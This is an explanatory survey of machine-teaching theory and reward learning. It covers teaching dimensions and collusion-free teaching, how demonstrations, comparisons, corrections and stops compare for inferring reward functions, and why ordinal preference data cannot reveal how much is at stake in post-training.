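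Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *Preference-based Teaching*, gave a version that is easier to picture. The teacher and learner share a preference order over the targets, and the learner picks its favorite among those that fit the examples, so the teacher doesn't have to rule out any target that ranks below the true one. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for the hardest target under the best possible order. If the learner prefers "accept nothing" to everything else, it needs no examples for that target and a single "yes" for any other, so the dimension is again 1. Gao and colleagues show that the recursive and preference-based dimensions are equal for every finite class.

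When there are infinitely many possible targets, identifying the target exactly can take more examples than approximating it. Suppose the target is a cutoff that could be any number between 0 and 1. Two examples can locate it to any desired precision, but no finite number of examples can rule out every other cutoff. A learner that prefers the highest cutoff consistent with the examples needs only one example, the cutoff itself labeled "yes". Gao and colleagues prove that, for a learner with suitable preferences, six examples are enough to identify a half-space, whatever the number of features. Each example is a point with unlimited precision, though, so it can hold any amount of information.

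Some of these preferences resemble assumptions people already make. In an example from Zilles and colleagues, each item has four yes-or-no features, and the target requires particular values for some of them. The teacher shows two acceptable items, 0100 and 0111. Most people would conclude that the first feature must be 0, the second must be 1 and the other two don't matter, because a helpful teacher would have varied every feature that was free to vary. With this assumption, two examples are enough for any number of features m. The ordinary teaching dimension is 2^m, because the class also includes a rule that accepts nothing, and teaching that rule requires showing every item labeled "no". With 20 features, that is about a million examples.

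### How the choice of an example carries information

In the accept-one-or-none class, a single example can identify one of n + 1 targets. As with a cutoff, nearly all of that information comes from the teacher's choice of item, not from the label. Choosing one item from a million can convey up to about 20 bits. A learner that asks its own questions can't gain information this way, because it already knows which item it asked about.

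There is a limit to how much the teacher's choice can convey. Simon (2025), in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs*, cites a result that a class with n items and recursive teaching dimension d has at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

targets, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. For d = 1 this is n + 1, so the accept-one-or-none class is as large as it can be. For d = 2 and a million items, it is about 500 billion, or 39 bits. The sum is never more than (n + 1)^d, so each example conveys at most log(n + 1) bits on average.

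If teacher and learner could agree on any code, they could exceed this limit. With two possible labels for each of n items, there are 2n labeled examples, and a codebook could assign a different target to each one.

### Collusion

Zilles and colleagues describe a simple code for teaching any of n targets with one example. The teacher and the learner number all the targets and all the items, and agree that each item stands for the target with the same number. The learner then looks up the target and ignores the item's label. Theorists call this collusion, or a coding trick. If they allowed it, the number of examples needed would not measure how hard the targets are to convey. A human teacher who didn't share the numbering with the learner also couldn't use it.

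Gao and colleagues note that no definition of collusion is generally accepted, partly because all teaching is coding to some extent. Goldman and Kearns avoided the problem by requiring the examples to work for every learner whose guess fits them. Most later models use a weaker rule that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. Under this rule, a learner that settles on a target after seeing some examples must still settle on it after seeing more examples that agree with that target.

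The codebook breaks this rule because if someone adds item 5 to item 3, the learner can't tell which of them is the code. The rule holds for preference-based teaching, where additional correct examples can rule out other candidates but never the target, so the target remains the most preferred candidate that fits the examples.

The rule also excludes some pairs of teaching sets. Suppose the examples for target A also fit target B, and the examples for B also fit A. The two sets combined fit both targets, so the learner would have to choose both A and B. A scheme without such pairs is called non-clashing. According to *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026), non-clashing teaching needs the fewest examples of any model that obeys the rule and presents all examples at once.

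A small class discovered by the computer scientist Manfred Warmuth shows that the rule still permits some codes. It has ten targets and five items arranged in a circle. Five of the targets accept two neighboring items, and the other five also accept the item opposite the pair. Any two labeled examples that fit one target also fit at least one other, so the recursive teaching dimension is 3. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a non-clashing scheme that uses only two examples per target. For instance, showing that items 2 and 4 are acceptable stands for the target that accepts 1, 2 and 4. Its mirror image, the target that accepts 2, 4 and 5, fits those examples just as well, so the learner can choose correctly only because it agreed on the convention with the teacher beforehand.

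### Teaching and the VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for cutoffs, because no cutoff gives a lower item a "yes" and a higher one a "no", and 3 for half-planes. A learner needs on the order of d/ε randomly drawn examples, where d is the VC dimension, to mislabel at most a fraction ε of new items. If the VC dimension also limited the number of examples a teacher needs to choose, every class that is easy to learn from random data would be easy to teach.

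| Class | VC dimension | Teaching dimension | Recursive teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cutoff among n items | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One of n items, or none | 1 | n | 1 |
| n targets, each with an item of its own and a binary number | log n | 1 | 1 |
| Warmuth's class | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| All possible labelings of n items | n | n | n |

The ordinary teaching dimension can be far above the VC dimension or far below it. Goldman and Kearns built the class in the table's third row to show that it can be far below. Each target accepts one item that no other target accepts, so that item is enough to teach the target. The labels of another log n items give the target's number in binary, and these items can have every combination of labels.

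The recursive teaching dimension follows the VC dimension more closely. In 2010, Doliwa, Simon and Zilles showed that it is no larger than the VC dimension for several kinds of class, including all those with VC dimension 1. It is larger for Warmuth's class, and the highest ratio anyone has found is 5/3. In *Open Problem* (2015), Simon and Zilles asked whether it is always at most a constant times the VC dimension. The only general bound known at the time was exponential in the VC dimension and grew with the number of targets.

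A 2016 result gave a bound of d × 2^(d+1), which no longer depended on the number of targets. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) lowered the bound to 39.3752d² − 3.6330d. For d = 20, the bound drops from about 42 million examples to fewer than 16,000.

Hu and colleagues build a teaching set for the easiest target in stages. A class of VC dimension d can label x items in at most (ex/d)^d ways if x is greater than d. Once x is about 4.7d, this is less than 1.72^x, far below the 2^x conceivable labelings. They then pick about 3.5x labeled examples that fit as few targets as possible, but at least one. They show that the remaining targets can label any x − 1 items in at most 1.72^(x−1) ways, so the same step works again with x reduced by 1. When x reaches 1, only one target is left. The total number of examples is about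 3.5 × (x + (x − 1) + … + 1), which grows with x² and therefore with d². Removing targets never raises the VC dimension, so the argument also covers every later round of recursive teaching. This method would give a linear bound only if each stage used a fixed number of examples, however large x is.

### The open question of a linear bound

As of November 2026, nobody had proved or refuted a linear bound. Simon confirmed it in 2025 for two families of classes based on graphs, where the recursive teaching dimension equals the VC dimension d or is one less. In *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025) explain why progress has been slow. All the general bounds come from the same greedy method, which repeatedly adds the k labeled examples that leave the fewest targets. They constructed classes that have small teaching sets, but where the greedy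 method produces larger and larger sets as the number of targets grows if k is below a small fraction of d. A linear bound could still be true, but analyzing the method more carefully for small k won't prove it.

Whether the non-clashing dimension can ever exceed the VC dimension is also open. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, present a proof that it can't, but the proof wrongly assumes that in a class of VC dimension d, some set of d labeled examples always fits exactly one target. Warmuth's class has VC dimension 2, but no two labeled examples fit exactly one of its targets. Khazaliya and Kuske, writing later in 2026, still list the question as open, but they settle it for one family. They show that two examples per target are enough when each target accepts a point in a planar graph (a network drawn without crossing lines) and that point's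 neighbors.

There has been more progress on a related problem, sample compression, where the goal is to keep only a few examples from a labeled sample and still recover all of its labels. This is harder than teaching in one respect, because the examples have to come from the given sample. For ten years, the best bound that depended only on the VC dimension, d, was exponential in d. In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues published a proof in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that on the order of d² log² d examples are enough. A system of AI agents at Google found the proof. Simon expects progress on either problem to help with the other, but Cai and colleagues still cite the 2017 result as the bound for recursive teaching.

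The number of examples does have a linear bound in the VC dimension when teaching is more interactive. In one of Mansouri and colleagues' models, the teacher gives one example at a time and sees the learner's guess after each. The learner's preferences can depend on its current guess and on which targets are still possible. Each target in Warmuth's class then takes just one example. But the class's five items allow only ten labeled examples, and this scheme uses each one for a different target, which looks very much like a codebook. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that collusion is not well understood when teaching happens in steps.

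### What the counts assume about human teachers

All these numbers are for an ideal teacher. In Mansouri and colleagues' framework, the teacher knows the target, and the teacher and the learner both know the hypothesis class and the learner's preferences.

An evaluator who can recognize a good output but can't state the rule behind it could teach a cutoff among n items with two examples. They would first have to find the cutoff, which would take about log n judgments of their own. Teaching complexity counts only the examples given to the learner, not the work of finding them.

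The teacher's knowledge of the learner is just as important. Zilles and colleagues note that a human teacher may not represent a target as the machine does. A learner that wrongly assumes its teacher is helpful can draw confident but false conclusions. Suppose that exactly one of a million items is acceptable, and a person who doesn't know what the learner assumes shows it items at random. The first item is almost certainly unacceptable, so the learner concludes that nothing is acceptable, because a helpful teacher would have shown it the acceptable item. It holds to this conclusion until that item turns up, on average after about half a million examples. A learner without that assumption would need about as many examples, but until then it would treat the target as still unidentified.

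A neural network's training procedure determines its order of preference among the functions that fit the data. Nobody can write that order down, so an evaluator can't use it to plan examples the way the theory requires.

Choosing the examples is hard even for a teacher who fully knows the target and the learner. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem. Each example rules out some rivals, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. No known algorithm solves this quickly in every case. A simple approximation is to keep adding the example that rules out the most remaining rivals. The ratio of the resulting set's size to the smallest set's size is at most about the natural logarithm of the number of rivals, which is about 14 for a million rivals.

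The minimum number of examples is no easier to compute in models with a helpful teacher. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can compute the recursive teaching dimension. For non-clashing teaching, Khazaliya and Kuske prove that deciding whether one example per target suffices is NP-complete, and so probably infeasible for large classes. This is true even for the planar graphs they study, where two examples are always enough. People who choose examples by intuition therefore have no practical way, in general, to check how close they are to the minimum.

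## Demonstrations and comparisons as ways to convey a reward function

In the teaching models above, each example is an item with a label. People who train robots and other agents also demonstrate a task or compare two ways of doing it, and the learner usually has to infer a reward function from this feedback. To combine these different kinds of feedback, the learner needs a common account of what each one implies about the reward.

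### Every answer as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Each option stands for a behavior, and the evaluator is more likely to choose an option if its behavior has a higher reward:

P(option c) = e^(β × r(c)) / sum over all options c′ of e^(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the behavior that option c stands for, and β measures the evaluator's reliability. The evaluator chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is large. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

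To interpret a new form of feedback, a developer has to specify the options and the behaviors they stand for. The table shows how Jeon and colleagues do this for a robot. A trajectory is the sequence of situations the robot encounters and actions it takes.

| Feedback | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The preferred trajectory |
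| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The demonstrated trajectory |
| Off switch | Switch the robot off, or do nothing | Stopping at that point, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the evaluator could give | A random trajectory that complies with the instruction |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the evaluator expected it to do |

A learner can get more information from feedback by considering the options that the evaluator passed over. A robot that stands still complies with the instruction "Do not go into the water", but an evaluator who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The evaluator also chooses the form of feedback. If an evaluator could have corrected the robot's path but switched it off instead, the learner can infer that switching it off was the better response.

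The drawback of demonstrations is that the learner often has to guess which options the evaluator considered. Suppose an evaluator demonstrates a long route because they don't know about a shortcut. A learner that assumes the evaluator considered every route will wrongly conclude that they dislike the shortcut.

### From choices to constraints

If the evaluator is perfectly reliable, each choice implies that the chosen behavior has at least as much reward as every other option. These implications take a simple form when the reward is linear, that is, a weighted sum of features.

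Suppose a robot crosses a building with white and gray floor tiles. It receives a reward of w for each white tile it steps on and g for each gray one. The evaluator's true weights are w = −1 and g = −2.5, so every tile lowers the robot's total reward, and gray tiles lower it more. The learner knows the three possible routes but not the weights.

| Route | White tiles | Gray tiles | Reward | True value |
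|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 2 | w + 2g | −6 |
| Middle | 3 | 1 | 3w + g | −5.5 |
| Long | 7 | 0 | 7w | −7 |

If the evaluator prefers the middle route to the short one, the learner can infer that 3w + g ≥ w + 2g, or g ≤ 2w. On a graph with w on one axis and g on the other, the weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-plane whose boundary passes through the origin. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any choice, so only their direction from the origin matters, and the comparison rules out half of all directions.

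If the evaluator demonstrates the middle route, the learner can infer that it is at least as good as both alternatives. This gives the same constraint as before and a second one, 3w + g ≥ 7w, or g ≥ 4w. Together they imply that tiles carry a penalty and that the penalty for a gray tile is between two and four times that for a white one, which leaves only about 3.5% of directions.

The demonstration is this informative only because the middle route turned out to be best. The expected information before the evaluator answers is much lower. It is at most 1.6 bits, because there are three possible demonstrations, and about 1.2 bits if all directions are equally likely. The comparison conveys 1 bit. Most real tasks offer far more than three trajectories, so demonstrations can have a larger advantage.

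### Choosing demonstrations that pin down the behavior

In this building, the middle route is best whenever the penalty for a gray tile is between two and four times the penalty for a white one, so a learner with any weights in that range would choose the right route. A behavior's behavioral equivalence class is the set of all reward functions for which it is optimal. In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal behavior, and demonstrations in one environment can't separate them. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) therefore made the behavioral equivalence class the teacher's goal.

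Some demonstrations narrow down the possible reward functions more than others. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, a grid has six cells, one of them gray. If a demonstration starts where crossing the gray cell would not shorten the route, it shows that gray is no better than white, but the two could still be equally good. A demonstration from the top right corner, where the robot takes a detour to avoid the gray cell, is enough to establish the whole equivalence class.

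Their algorithm finds a small set of demonstrations in five steps:

1. Compute the best action in every state, using the true reward function.
2. For each state and each alternative action, write down the half-space of weights for which the best action is at least as good as the alternative.
3. Remove half-spaces that follow from the others.
4. Generate a demonstration from every possible starting state and record which of the remaining half-spaces it implies.
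5. Keep adding the demonstration that implies the most half-spaces not yet covered, until none are left.

The last step is the greedy set-cover method that teachers can also use to look for small teaching sets, and its result gives an estimate of the teaching dimension for rewards. For any given number of demonstrations, the greedy choice covers at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the number of half-spaces that the best choice could cover.

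An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes picks the demonstrations that most reduce the volume of the remaining region of reward weights, which can make it stop too early. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the learner infers that their values are equal. The remaining region is then a flat slice with no volume, although it can still contain many different reward functions.

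Brown and Niekum compared the volume method with the set-cover algorithm on 20 random grids, each with 81 cells and eight features. The volume method chose 8.5 state–action pairs on average, and the learner then took the wrong action in 19% of states. The set-cover algorithm chose 17.2 pairs, and the learner was wrong in 0.7% of states. The set-cover algorithm also took less than a second, while the most precise version of the volume method took nearly three hours.

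Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes its demonstrations were chosen to be informative, like the learners in the cooperative teaching models above. It favors reward functions for which the demonstrations are both optimal and close to the best a teacher could have chosen. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned more than a standard learner did from the same well-chosen demonstrations.

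### Few answers and unlimited answers

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared demonstrations with three other forms of feedback: comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They assumed a perfectly reliable evaluator and used a small grid of white and gray cells to measure the share of possible weights that remained after each kind of feedback.

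When each form of feedback was tested with five randomly drawn answers, demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions the most, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A demonstration gives several constraints, because the evaluator chooses one action over the others at each step. The other forms give one constraint per answer.

With unlimited answers, comparisons left the smallest region of possible reward functions, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Demonstrations narrow the region less than comparisons because they only show that the best trajectory from a given start is better than the others from that start. They don't directly show which of two inferior trajectories is better, or how trajectories from different starts compare.

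For example, the evaluator always demonstrates the middle one of the three routes above, so further demonstrations add nothing. But the evaluator can also compare the two inferior routes, and prefers the short one to the long one. This implies that w + 2g ≥ 7w, or g ≥ 3w, so the penalty for a gray tile is at most three times that for a white one, rather than four.

Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons never leave a larger region of possible reward weights than unlimited demonstrations, because every constraint from a demonstration also follows from the answer to some comparison. The region is strictly smaller only if at least one comparison rules out weights that the demonstrations allow, and Larian and colleagues assume that the environment contains such a comparison. For corrections, the corresponding assumption requires at least two starting states, because a correction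 compares trajectories with the same start.

An emergency stop conveys even less. It compares stopping with continuing along the same trajectory, so it can only provide information about features that occur on that trajectory.

The change in order did not occur at any budget Larian and colleagues tested. They varied the number of answers from 1 to 20 and drew 100 random sets for each number. Demonstrations left the smallest region of weights every time, and comparisons came close only at about 15 answers or more. A single demonstration left a narrow wedge of weights, so in this grid it conveyed very roughly as much as 15 random comparisons. If a demonstration took an evaluator less time than that many comparisons, it would also convey more information per hour, but the experiment had no human evaluators and didn't measure time.

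Comparisons overtook demonstrations much sooner in an earlier experiment by Jeon and colleagues. They used eight grids of 25 × 25 cells, four for teaching and four for testing, and repeated the experiment with 50 reward functions. The learner could ask ten questions. Demonstrations were more informative at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons narrowed the weights more slowly but eventually conveyed more. A learner that could ask for either did better than one limited to demonstrations, and needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons.

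The crossover probably came earlier because the learner chose the questions. If it knows that the penalty for a gray tile is between two and four times the penalty for a white one, it can look for two trajectories that trade three white tiles for one gray tile, and the evaluator's choice between them will cut the range in half. The learner could often have predicted the answer to a random comparison. It can also choose where a demonstration starts and ends, but the evaluator will always respond with the best trajectory, which may be the same for all the weights that are still possible.

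A learner given randomly drawn comparisons can stop improving well before it performs as well as it could. In another gridworld experiment, reported in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues gave a learner up to 15 demonstrations or 40 comparisons that it did not choose. Its regret, the reward it lost by not acting optimally, was close to zero after about four demonstrations. With comparisons, regret fell at first but then leveled off above zero. Corrections reduced regret faster than comparisons did, although comparisons reduced the learner's uncertainty about the reward function faster. A learner can act well while remaining uncertain about the reward, as long as nearly the same behavior is optimal under all the reward functions it still considers possible.

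### Why one environment may not be enough

That remaining uncertainty can lead to a worse choice when the robot moves to another environment. Suppose the learner has seen only the demonstration of the middle route and settles on a penalty for gray tiles that is 3.5 times the penalty for white ones. In a second building, it has to choose between a route with two gray tiles and one with six white tiles. It takes the white route, for a true reward of −6, when the gray route would have given −5.

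More feedback from the first building doesn't always solve this problem. If every route there crossed exactly one gray tile, g would cancel out of every comparison, so even unlimited feedback would provide no information about it. Larian and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two trajectories in a second environment differ in a way that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce. The true weights can then change in some direction without affecting any answer in the first environment. A large enough change in that direction reverses at least one answer in the second. The learner can't detect the error without feedback from the second environment.

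Larian and colleagues tested how much the layout matters by sampling 200 grids of six cells and computing which weights fit all the optimal demonstrations in each. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of weights, while others left a much larger region, typically when more of the cells were gray. These regions are based only on demonstrations, and comparisons could have narrowed some of them further.

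Larian and colleagues extended the set-cover algorithm to several environments. The teacher first picks environments that together make every available constraint possible, then picks feedback within them until it has covered all those constraints. They tested the method in two domains, each with 50 environments that shared a reward function, and held out ten environments in each domain for evaluation. One domain consisted of 6 × 6 grids. In the other, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava. For comparison, a second teacher gave the same number of answers but drew them uniformly from the training environments.

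The set-cover teacher achieved zero regret in the held-out environments of the 6 × 6 grids with every form of feedback, and near-zero regret in the lava domain. With the uniform teacher, some regret remained in both domains. The table shows how many environments each teacher used, averaged over ten runs.

| Form of feedback | Grids, set cover | Grids, uniform | Lava, set cover | Lava, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
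| Demonstration | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Correction | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparison | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stop | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The two teachers used similar numbers of environments, so the gain came mostly from which environments and answers the set-cover teacher picked. In the lava domain, emergency stops even worked better than comparisons with the uniform teacher. Evaluators tend to stop an agent just before it enters lava, which reveals the most important part of the reward. Two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava, so most comparisons reveal little about that part.

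The set-cover teacher knows the true weights and exactly how every training environment works, so its results are a benchmark for well-chosen feedback.

### How reliability changes the order

All of these constraints assume that the evaluator makes no mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption and calculates how much information the best available question of each form would convey at different values of β. It finds that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when β is low and less informative when β is high, even if β is the same for both forms.

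A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. An evaluator cares about one of two features and either likes or dislikes it, so there are four possible targets. Each feature has 22 options: one boldly in favor, one boldly against, ten mildly in favor and ten mildly against. For the feature the evaluator cares about, a bold option is worth 2 if it matches their preference and −2 if it doesn't. A mild option is worth 1 or −1. All options for the other feature are worth 0.

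The evaluator gives a demonstration by picking any one of the 44 options. In a comparison, the learner picks a feature and offers the evaluator only that feature's two bold options.

| β | Chance of demonstrating the best option | Bits from a demonstration | Chance of a right answer when the comparison is relevant | Bits from a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.11 | 88% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.42 | 98% | 0.44 |
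| 3 | 64% | 1.77 | Almost 100% | 0.50 |

An unreliable evaluator has many ways to give a poor demonstration but only one way to get a comparison wrong. The learner can make the evaluator's choice easier, and the answer more informative, by leaving out the mild options. But the learner doesn't know which feature matters, so half of its comparisons are about the wrong one, and a comparison can't reveal more than half a bit on average. A demonstration by a reliable evaluator reveals both the feature and the preference, which is 2 bits.

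In practice, β can also differ between forms. A demonstration requires the evaluator to plan and carry out a whole trajectory. If they misjudge how the environment will respond to their actions, the demonstration will be worse, but they can still compare two finished trajectories correctly. In the extreme case, nobody can demonstrate the task.

A learner that assumes too high a β treats the evaluator's mistakes as strong evidence. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when the evaluator makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming too low a β is safer. If the evaluator is perfect, the true reward function still fits the answers at least as well as any other, and the learner is only less confident than it could be.

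Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study in which seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were slippery, while the comparisons were easy. Estimating β separately for each form, from answers about known reward functions, improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which form to ask for. Starting with demonstrations and then switching to comparisons, as many developers do, is therefore not always the best order. The study doesn't show how often the order should be reversed, because the researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose.

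### Six forms of feedback side by side

Most of the experiments above used small grids and reward functions with a few weights. Metz and colleagues compared six forms of feedback on larger tasks, using neural networks as reward models. They tested ten simulated environments: six in which a body walks, runs, hops or swims, one with a robot arm, and three with highway driving. For each form, they generated five datasets of 10,000 answers, trained reward models on them, and then trained agents on those reward models with reinforcement learning.

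The answers came from programs, not people:

| Form of feedback | How the program produced an answer |
|---|---|
| Score | Converted the true reward of a segment of up to 50 steps to a scale from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Picked the segment with the higher true reward, leaving out pairs with similar rewards |
| Demonstration | Used the best segment from several trained expert agents |
| Correction | Paired a segment with a better one by an expert agent from the same starting point |
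| Description | Gave the average true reward of a group of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | Picked the group with the higher average reward |

In three environments, some forms of feedback produced agents that performed as well as the experts. In others, such as a four-legged walker and a swimmer, agents did significantly worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations were best for the swimmer. Other forms matched or beat comparisons across the environments, so with 10,000 answers, comparisons didn't have the advantage they have in theory with unlimited data. That theory concerns how many linear reward functions remain possible, whereas Metz and colleagues measured how well an agent performed after training on one learned function.

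A reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. Reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections correlated less with the true reward than the other models, yet in the humanoid environment, agents trained on demonstrations came close to expert performance. For the four-legged walker, the predicted rewards closely followed the true ones, but the agents performed poorly. As with behavioral equivalence classes, a reward function can differ from the true one and still lead to good behavior.

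Metz and colleagues also added random errors to the answers. Reward models trained on descriptions lost the least accuracy, and those trained on scores and comparisons lost more. Moderate errors in corrections sometimes improved the agents' performance, possibly because they kept the reward model from relying too much on pairs that were nearly equal. Averaging the reward models from all six forms of feedback matched the best single form for a running body called HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average single form for a two-legged walker.

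The strong results for descriptions depend heavily on the simulation. Each description gave the reward model the average true reward for a narrow group of states and actions, while a comparison conveyed at most one bit about the total rewards of two whole segments. The same number of answers therefore carried much more information when they were descriptions. A human evaluator would have to accurately score 10,000 abstract groups of joint positions and movements to provide the same descriptions.

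The simulation also affected the other forms. Metz and colleagues left out pairs with similar rewards, which are the comparisons people find hardest. The simulated errors mainly reversed close comparisons, so they may understate human errors such as misclicks and misunderstandings. For demonstrations, the program added noise to finished recordings instead of simulating someone who makes a mistake and has to recover from it. The experts weren't optimal either. The four used for the two-legged walker scored from about 3,700 to 5,900. Because every form had the same number of answers, the experiment doesn't show which form would be best for a fixed amount of human time.

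## What a score adds to a ranking, and how little one score says about a long output

A comparison shows which of two outputs is better, but not by how much. Economists call information about order ordinal and information about the size of differences cardinal. If a system only had to answer one prompt, order would be enough, because the developer would just need the best answer. But training changes a system's answers to many prompts at once, and improving one answer can make another worse. To judge whether such a trade is worthwhile, a developer has to know how large both changes are.

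### Same comparisons, different best model

Suppose a developer is choosing between two models, A and B, that differ on only two prompts. A gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose, and B polishes an email better, by 3 units of reward. The table compares the models when A's advantage on the dose question is 1 unit and when it is 10, counting the worse answer to each prompt as 0.

| A's advantage on the dose question | Comparisons | Total for A | Total for B | Better model |
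|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wins on the dose, B on the email | 1 | 3 | B |
| 10 | A wins on the dose, B on the email | 10 | 3 | A |

The comparisons are the same in both rows, so the developer can't tell from them which model is better. Repeating them doesn't help, because a reliable evaluator will give the same answers.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a general version in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. No algorithm that learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always find the best available model, however many comparisons it gets. The proof uses two models like A and B and two sets of preferences that agree on every prompt but weigh the prompts differently. Both sets produce the same data, so the algorithm picks the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them. The problem arises even with a single evaluator, so it isn't caused by disagreement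 between people.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes and that some trade-offs are unavoidable. If the developer could train a model that gave A's answer about the dose and B's version of the email, the stakes wouldn't matter. To show that trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. The average error fell, but the error on 27% of the examples ended up higher than at the start. Some of those increases may come from overfitting rather than a conflict between prompts.

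In the example, the missing information is a single bit, namely which model is better overall. An evaluator could supply it by comparing the two models directly. Real models answer an enormous variety of prompts, however, and Whitfill and Slocum think such a comparison could take one person weeks.

### How much a developer can lose

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, calculate how bad the resulting choice can be. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed collection of strategies for answering, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which query. The model can't distinguish every query it will receive, so it has to use the same strategy for some queries that call for different ones. They assume the evaluator can make unlimited, error-free comparisons between any two strategies on any query.

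They prove that for every pretrained model and every training method, some set of values makes the result fall short of the best achievable model by a factor on the order of √m, where m is the number of strategies. In the proof, they treat queries as voters and strategies as candidates in an election. They divide the queries into groups that are nearly indistinguishable to any model the training could produce, then choose values so that each group favors a different strategy.

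Suppose, for example, that there are 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of queries, each with its own favorite strategy. In nine groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, and the favorite is only slightly better than the rest. In the tenth group, the favorite is worth 1 and the others almost nothing. Using the tenth group's favorite for every query gives an average value of 0.109. But the comparisons don't reveal in which group the choice matters most. If a learner picks one of the ten favorites at random and uses it for every query, the expected average value is only 0.019, about a sixth as much.

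The theorem guarantees that such values exist but doesn't show how often developers encounter them. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suspect that they are common in reasoning tasks. A model that backtracks to recheck its work writes longer answers, which may narrowly lose most comparisons, but backtracking sometimes prevents a serious error. For each of 50 questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human evaluator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. Because both answers were always correct, the experiment left out the cases where backtracking prevents an error.

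Evaluators could largely solve the problem by making a few cardinal judgments, such as flagging especially poor answers or stating how strong a preference is. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a voting method that needs on the order of log² m such judgments to come within a constant factor of the best choice.

### Can inconsistent choices reveal the stakes?

Real evaluators are not perfectly consistent, and their inconsistency can carry cardinal information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator prefers A's answer about the dose 73% of the time if it is better by 1 unit, and more than 99.99% of the time if it is better by 10. With enough comparisons, a learner could tell the two rows of the table apart, so an evaluator who sometimes errs can convey more about the stakes than one who never does. *ResponseRank* (2025) attributes the success of common RLHF methods partly to the fact that differences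 between fitted rewards meaningfully measure preference strength.

How often evaluators prefer one answer to another is a poor measure of large differences in quality. If one answer is better by 6 units, the evaluator picks the worse one about once in 400 comparisons, and if it is better by 10, about once in 22,000. A learner would need hundreds of comparisons or more to tell these cases apart. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of an obvious spelling mistake and a piece of dangerous medical advice. Evaluators reject both nearly every time, so the two look equally serious when judged by frequency. Preference datasets also usually contain just one comparison per pair of answers, so the reward model has to estimate frequencies by pooling pairs it treats as similar.

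The learner also has to know how inconsistency in people's choices relates to value. Suppose people choose between answers worth u and v with probabilities proportional to those values. They then prefer an answer worth 2 to one worth 1 two thirds of the time, and prefer one worth 20 to one worth 10 just as often. Multiplying all the values for a prompt by ten doesn't change any frequency, so the frequencies don't show how much is at stake. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that in this case the loss can grow in proportion to m rather than √m. This choice rule makes the same predictions as the usual Bradley–Terry formula with r equal to the natural logarithm of u, so no number of comparisons can show whether a developer should add up r or u across prompts. And if evaluators notice some kinds of difference more easily than others, the frequencies partly reflect how noticeable a difference is instead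 of how much it matters.

### Asking how much better

To get the missing information, Whitfill and Slocum asked evaluators to choose the better of two answers and then state how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to get it instead of the other. Unlike points on a rating scale, amounts of money have meaningful ratios, since $5 is worth five times as much as $1. They divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation so that evaluators who named large sums didn't dominate. They then trained models so that differences in reward matched the stated payments as closely as possible.

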